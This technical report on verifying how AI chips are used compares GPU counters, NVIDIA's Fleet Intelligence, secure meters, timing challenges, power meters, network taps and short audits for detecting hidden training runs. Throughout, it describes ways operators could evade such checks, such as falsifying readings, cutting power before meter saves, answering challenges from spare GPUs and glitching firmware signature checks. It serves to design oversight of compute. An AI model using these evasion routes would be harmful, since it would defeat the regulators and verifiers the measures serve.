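The comparison also checks only one of the nine signals that the classifier uses. An operator could report power truthfully but falsify memory use or clock speeds, and a power meter cannot show how much power went to the tensor cores or NVLink. The meter is probably most useful for checking gaps in the readings. If DCGM readings stop for an hour while the server keeps drawing full power, the verifier has good reason to ask what the server was doing. The meter would have to belong to the verifier, because the operator could also falsify readings from its own meter.

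### Meters that the owner cannot reset

O'Gara and colleagues propose building "secure meters" into future chips. These would count much the same things as performance counters, including arithmetic operations, tensor-core use and data sent off the chip. The user could not reset them, and the chip would sign their values. O'Gara and colleagues present the proposal, which came out of a workshop in August 2024, as a subject for research, not a finished design.

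A secure meter could feed a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. This would solve much of the problem of gaps in the readings, since an owner who blocked them for a week would still have to explain the higher total at the end. GPM's running totals are the closest equivalent on current chips, but they reset after a reboot and reach the verifier through the driver.

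Storing the total is hard because flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, wears out if the chip writes to it constantly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour and adding a capacitor that holds enough energy to save the latest value if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power just before each save and keep about an hour of work out of the total, which for an H100 at half load is about 1.8 × 10^18 operations.

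Meters inside the chip still depend on the chip's physical security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much smaller chip, the guarantee processor, which would check the workload and sign the results. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing key, so the owner could no longer produce signed reports, true or false.

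A separate processor has the advantage that rival states could both inspect it. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing randomly chosen chips with it, and also using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting any result that at least two of them agree on. Ideally, they would place the processor on the path that data takes in and out of the GPU, for example in the network card, so that it would not have to rely on the GPU's reports about itself. A card in that position could also read the GPU's memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential computing currently blocks such access by other companies' devices.

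Physical protection of this kind exists, though for much smaller devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard, all made to protect cryptographic keys. An AI chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat, and its enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. Verification needs less protection than enforcement does, because an enclosure that reliably shows signs of tampering would be enough if inspectors visit. Petrie and Aarne point to the seals and cameras that inspectors already use for nuclear material.

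They estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started in October 2026, this would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. Devices that operators can add to existing servers would be quicker to deploy but easier for an owner to disconnect.

A firmware update might be quicker still. NVIDIA's GPUs already contain small processors for managing the chip, and Petrie and Aarne report that one of them has full access to everything in the GPU. The forum user's account suggests that the same processor supplies the signed measurements for attestation. NVIDIA could probably add a few counter values to that signed report without designing a new chip. Only NVIDIA could do this, because the GPU rejects firmware without the company's signature. Outsiders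 would have difficulty checking the code, since it runs on a proprietary chip. A skilled owner might also get past the signature check by disturbing the chip's power supply during the check, a known attack on chips that lack protection against it.

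## Can a verifier get the signals without control of the machine?

A verifier without administrator rights can get readings from the restricted counters only if an administrator helps. The administrator can give the verifier's account access to the counters, collect readings and pass them on, or install software that sends readings to NVIDIA. Timing tests and instruments outside the server don't need the counters, but they cannot measure tensor-core, DRAM or NVLink activity directly.

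### A narrow permission

On R610 drivers, an administrator can give an auditor's account the profiler-device capability with a single command. NVIDIA also describes granting it to a group of accounts, which would suit an audit team whose members change. The auditor can then read counters for the whole GPU without any other power over the machine. DCGM may still need root, so the auditor should check beforehand which tools work with this permission alone.

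The grant covers the whole machine, so a host with several tenants on one server would have to limit the auditor's account to the developer's GPUs. Even then, NVLink counters might include some of the other tenants' traffic. An account that can use a GPU can normally also run programs on it, so the auditor could slow the developer's job or spy on it through timing measurements.

The permission doesn't let a host choose which counters to release or how often the auditor may read them. A host that wants to hand over only one-second averages has to collect them itself.

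### Readings that the host collects

A host can run a privileged service that reads the counters and passes on only the metrics the host has chosen. NVIDIA's DCGM exporter, for example, publishes DCGM's metrics at a web address, where a monitoring system such as Prometheus collects them at regular intervals. A host could publish only tensor activity, DRAM activity and NVLink bytes.

The interval between readings also affects how much the verifier learns. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Usage*, the manual for a similar monitoring program, collects readings every 60 seconds. That is probably often enough to estimate the total arithmetic done in a month, since it yields about 43,000 readings, but too slow to show a training pattern that repeats every two seconds. A developer might accept the slower rate because it hides that pattern.

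Guan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *EROICA*, describe a much more detailed collector, which Alibaba Cloud built to find out why customers' training jobs run slowly. The company had used it for a year and a half on clusters with about 100,000 GPUs. It works as follows:

1. The customer adds one line to its training program, which lets EROICA time each training iteration.
2. If the average of the last 50 iterations is more than 5% slower than the fastest recent one, or the job seems stuck, EROICA starts a 20-second recording on all the job's GPUs at once.
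3. A privileged container samples GPU, DRAM, NVLink, PCIe and network activity 10,000 times a second. It writes the readings to a directory that it shares with the customer's container, whose own permissions stay the same.
4. Software in the customer's container reduces about 3 GB of data per GPU to a summary of about 30 KB. For each function in the program, the summary gives the share of time in which the function held up the job, the average use of the hardware it depends on, and how much that use varied.
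5. A central program compares the summaries and looks for GPUs that behave differently from the rest.

EROICA found the cause of 78 of 80 serious slowdowns that the company's other tools could not explain. So a host can discard nearly all of the raw readings and still keep what it needs for a particular purpose. In one test, the average and variation of each GPU's network traffic were enough to find a faulty network link that had halved the speed of a connection among 32 GPUs.

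A verifier could not use EROICA unchanged. Its iteration timer detects the call that updates a model's weights, which would be a strong sign of training. But a developer who wanted to hide training would leave out the line of code that turns the timer on. The summaries also include function names from the developer's code, which the developer would want removed. The privileged container is more useful to a verifier because it takes readings without relying on the developer's code. The host would need to send those readings somewhere the developer cannot alter them.

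Some GPU metrics are available to only one program at a time, so EROICA coordinates with the host's ordinary monitoring. Guan and colleagues encountered no conflicts in sessions of about 20 seconds. But they say that profiling can slow training and that most customers cannot tolerate it at regular intervals, so a verifier should expect resistance to frequent recordings this detailed.

Chen, Chien and colleagues (2026) object in *Seeing is believing* that sharing hardware readings with other containers raises security concerns and is impractical in a production public cloud. They don't explain the concerns, but two are fairly obvious. A customer who receives such frequent readings might learn something about another customer on the same server, and anyone who took over the privileged container would gain power over the host.

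The claim that the system is impractical is less convincing, because Alibaba Cloud ran it for its own customers. The largest job it diagnosed used 6,144 GPUs, and a customer that large probably doesn't share its servers. The objection is therefore strongest for servers shared by small customers, and weaker for the large training runs that most verification proposals concern. Sending the readings to a verifier instead of to the customers' containers would also remove the first of the two risks.

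Chen and colleagues propose keeping all the monitoring on the host. Their system, Unveil, samples about 400 signals per server every tenth of a second, with an overhead below 2%. This is good evidence that a host can monitor continuously without the customer's help. However, Unveil takes its GPU readings from nvidia-smi, so it doesn't test whether a host could collect the restricted counters with as little overhead.

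If the host runs the collector, the verifier has to trust the host not to alter the readings or leave out machines. This arrangement also fails where the tenant administers the driver.

### NVIDIA as the collector

NVIDIA already collects this kind of data from some customers through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners and operators of its data-centre GPUs and for cloud tenants. A small program on each server, the agent, sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud, and customers view them on a dashboard. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code and says the agent does not change the server's configuration.

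NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent gathers. It includes the restricted profiling metrics.

| Kind of data | Examples |
|---|---|
| Identity of the machine | Hostname, private and public IP addresses, serial numbers of GPUs and disks |
| Software | Versions of the driver, GPU firmware and operating system |
| Unprivileged readings | Power, temperature, clock speeds, memory in use, coarse utilisation |
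| Restricted profiling metrics | Tensor-core activity, DRAM activity, NVLink bytes, double-precision arithmetic |
| Running total | Energy used since the driver last loaded |

A customer who enrols therefore sends NVIDIA nearly everything that a verifier would ask for. The tensor readings distinguish integer, half-precision and double-precision work. The energy total would help to fill gaps. If the agent sent nothing for a week, the readings before and after would still give the week's energy use, provided the driver kept running. NVIDIA says here that the NVLink figure includes protocol headers, but says in its DCGM documentation that it doesn't. A verifier could check by sending a known amount of data between two GPUs.

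A verifier can also compare the serial numbers and addresses with purchase records, or with the machines in the building, to check that the developer has not left out any GPUs. The same information is sensitive for the developer because it shows what hardware the company has and where it is.

#### Who receives the data

The data goes to NVIDIA and to the customer's own team. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says that the service keeps it for 365 days by default and that customers can change this period. The documentation doesn't describe a role for outside verifiers, but the service has most of the features they would need. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, version 1.2 introduced access keys with three levels of permission, and version 1.6 made all the data available to other software. A developer could give a regulator a key to collect the readings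 directly from NVIDIA.

This would stop the developer from editing the readings after they reach NVIDIA. The customer can still delete machines from the inventory or shorten the retention period, so the regulator should keep its own copy.

NVIDIA describes the service as opt-in and installed by the customer. An administrator can withdraw a machine with one command, after which the agent sends nothing until someone enrols the machine again. A law or contract could require enrolment, and the dashboard shows when each machine last reported, so a regulator with access to it would notice if one stopped.

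#### What NVIDIA attests

Fleet Intelligence checks the integrity of GPUs once a day or on request. Like NVIDIA's other attestation, this check covers the chip's identity and firmware, not its workload. The check is available only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the service can report how busy an H100 is but cannot attest the chip.

Since version 1.5, customers can also request an inventory report with NVIDIA's digital signature. The signature proves that NVIDIA issued the report but does not prove that the data is true, because the operator still controls the driver and the agent.

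The verifier would therefore have to trust both NVIDIA and the operator. A domestic regulator might accept that, particularly if the signals supplemented other evidence. It would be much harder to accept under a treaty, because a rival of the United States is unlikely to let an American company collect the addresses, serial numbers and workloads of its AI chips.

### Timing tests that need no counters

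Monfared and colleagues time the GPU's answers instead of reading its counters. A challenger sends the GPU a task, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If another program is competing for the same part of the chip, the answer arrives late. They designed four tasks, each testing a different part.

| Task | What the GPU has to do | What other programs compete for |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try inputs to a hash function that needs a lot of memory, until one gives a result below a target | Ordinary arithmetic units and memory |
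| Verifiable delay function | Square large numbers repeatedly, where each step needs the previous result | Ordinary arithmetic units |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large random matrices until a result meets a condition | Tensor cores |
| Memory residency | Keep a large block of random data in GPU memory and calculate a hash from it on request | Space in GPU memory |

They tested the first two tasks on a T4 and the other two on an H100. In each case, they also ran language models on the same GPU to see whether this slowed the answers.

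Proof of work took longer when a small language model was running, and longer still with a larger one. But solving times depend partly on luck. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average over n puzzles has a relative error of about 1/√n. After 400 puzzles the error is still 5%, so a 10% slowdown would be barely detectable. The delay function gives much more consistent times because it always takes the same number of steps.

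The matrix puzzle is the most relevant to AI because it uses the tensor cores, and the larger language models slowed it more. The challenger doesn't need a powerful GPU to check the answer. To check that C is the product of A and B, it chooses a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. In the standard version of this method, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one check, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. For the experiment's 32,768 × 32,768 matrices, five checks need about 2,200 times less arithmetic than the multiplication.

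#### The memory test

The memory test gave the clearest result. The team filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and sent requests at unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart. The GPU can answer quickly only if the data is still in its own memory. When the team moved the data to the CPU's memory, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer, and the two sets of times were easy to tell apart. A language model with 72 billion parameters could not fit beside the data, so it pushed part of the data out and could be detected.

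Filling 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory with random data leaves 20 GB free. That is enough for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format, but training such a model normally takes well over 100 GB. Eight GPUs filled this way would still have 160 GB free in total, so the test limits the size of the model that a server can train but does not rule out training.

#### What the tests cost and prove

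Over ten minutes, the three continuous tasks raised the GPU's power draw, took up memory and noticeably slowed a language model running at the same time. The memory test had almost no effect on power or speed, but it permanently occupies most of the memory, which a company that serves large models could not accept. The tests make more sense for chips their owner has declared idle, for example under an agreement to stop using them.

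A late answer shows only that something else was using the chip, not whether it was training or inference, and the team reports no test against a training job. A developer could also use one GPU to answer on behalf of another. Monfared and colleagues suggest identifying the model of GPU that produced an answer from small rounding differences, but another H100 would produce the same differences. They accept this weakness, but a verifier could not, because a developer with 10,000 GPUs can easily set a few aside. The verifier would have to challenge all the GPUs at once or, in the memory test, give each one different data. The developer would then need a spare GPU for every one that it wanted to hide.

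The team describes its measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not proofs. It sets no alarm threshold and gives no error rates, which it leaves to future work. For now, a verifier could use a late answer as a reason to ask questions but not as evidence of a violation.

### Instruments outside the server

Power meters and network taps don't rely on the driver, but the verifier needs assurance that nobody has tampered with them or routed power or data around them.

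Power meter readings can reveal the repeating pattern of training, especially over long periods, but they are a poor measure of how much arithmetic the chips performed.

A network tap measures the data that passes between servers. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model, each GPU would send about 3.5 GB to other servers in every two-second training step. A server with eight GPUs would therefore send 14 GB a second on average, which a tap could easily detect. The timing of the traffic would also show which servers were working together.

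Chen and colleagues describe Pulse, a system that infers how a training job divides its work among GPUs. Pulse monitors network traffic at a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor, but it also relies on changes to the communication software in each training process. A verifier could not make those changes without the developer's cooperation.

The tap misses all NVLink traffic within a server. If the same model trained on a single server, each GPU would still send 24.5 GB per step to the others, but none of it would reach the network cable. The training text would arrive at only a few hundred kilobytes a second, and the developer could load it in advance. From outside, the server would look much like one that answers users' questions.

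The missing NVLink data is a small problem for a limit on the largest training runs but a serious one for a rule that covers fine-tuning. Eight H100s at half their peak rate would need about 800 years to perform 10^26 operations, so a run of that size has to use many servers and will produce network traffic. Where NVLink connects a whole rack, more of the traffic stays hidden, but even 72 H100s at the same rate would need almost 90 years.

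Taps can also disclose too much. A tap that copies unencrypted traffic could capture gradients or weights. A developer would reasonably insist on a device that records only the size and timing of the data, and would want to inspect it first. Power meters are safer in this respect because they never handle the data.

### Temporary access during an audit

A host can also open the counters only during an audit, on machines that no other tenant is using. This gives the verifier the most detailed evidence and exposes only the developer. NHR@FAU has a similar whole-server rule for its own users.

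With R610 drivers, an audit could proceed like this:

1. The verifier chooses the servers, preferably at random and with little notice.
2. The host moves any other tenants off those servers and checks that no other account can read the special files that control profiling.
3. The host gives the auditor's account the profiler-device capability.
4. The auditor takes its readings.
5. The host withdraws the capability and ends the auditor's programs.

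The last step matters because Linux normally checks a file's permissions when a program opens it. A running program might therefore keep its access after the host withdraws the permission.

This is much less convincing with older drivers, because the host has to interrupt the job the auditor came to inspect before it can allow access to the counters. The developer could then start a different job.

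The auditor may not need an account. Fleet Intelligence's agent has an offline mode that collects readings for a set time (five minutes in NVIDIA's example) and writes them to files without sending anything over the network. The host could run it while the auditor watches, and both could inspect the files before the auditor takes a copy.

Short audits work only if the verifier checks enough machines. Suppose a developer has 1,250 servers and secretly uses 5% of them for training. If the verifier picks 50 servers at random and always recognises training, the chance of finding at least one server used for training is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. But this assumes that the developer cannot stop the hidden work when the auditors arrive. Continuous averages from the host or a power meter would make stopping it harder to hide, because the change in activity would appear in the record.

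### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Signals | Whom the verifier must trust | What it exposes | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permission | All device-level counters | Whoever administers the driver | Activity on every GPU that the account can use | Yes, with R610 drivers |
| Host-run collection | The averages that the host chooses | The host | Only those averages, if the host filters well | Yes; EROICA has run at large scale |
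| Fleet Intelligence | Nearly all the useful averages | NVIDIA and the operator | Workload and hardware inventory, to NVIDIA as well | Yes, but not designed for verification |
| Timing tests | Signs that other work is using the GPU | Nobody for the readings, but the developer may use spare GPUs | Very little | As a research prototype |
| Power meter | Total power and its rhythm | Whoever installs and guards the meter | Little beyond the level of activity | Yes, but detection methods are still experimental |
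| Network tap | Size and timing of traffic between servers | Whoever installs and guards the tap | Possibly the data itself, if unencrypted | Yes, but detection methods are still experimental |
| Temporary access | All device-level counters, for a short time | Whoever administers the driver | The developer's job during the audit | The permissions exist; an audit procedure does not |

For an auditor with an account on someone else's machine, the best choice is for the host to grant the narrow permission for the length of the audit, on servers that only the developer is using. This lets the auditor choose what to measure without having administrator rights. On a server with several tenants, the auditor should ask the host for averages instead.

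A cloud company that reports on its customers should collect DCGM's averages itself and pass on only those the rule requires. Where customers administer their own drivers, the company could require those renting very large clusters to enrol in Fleet Intelligence or a similar agent. Because these customers control the software that produces the readings, the company should then compare the readings with its own power and network data.

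A verifier who trusts neither the machine nor its owner should rely on power meters and network taps, and use the memory test on chips the owner has declared idle. Together, these methods can probably expose a large training run spread over many servers. They are much less likely to catch fine-tuning on a single server, because the NVLink traffic never reaches the network tap.
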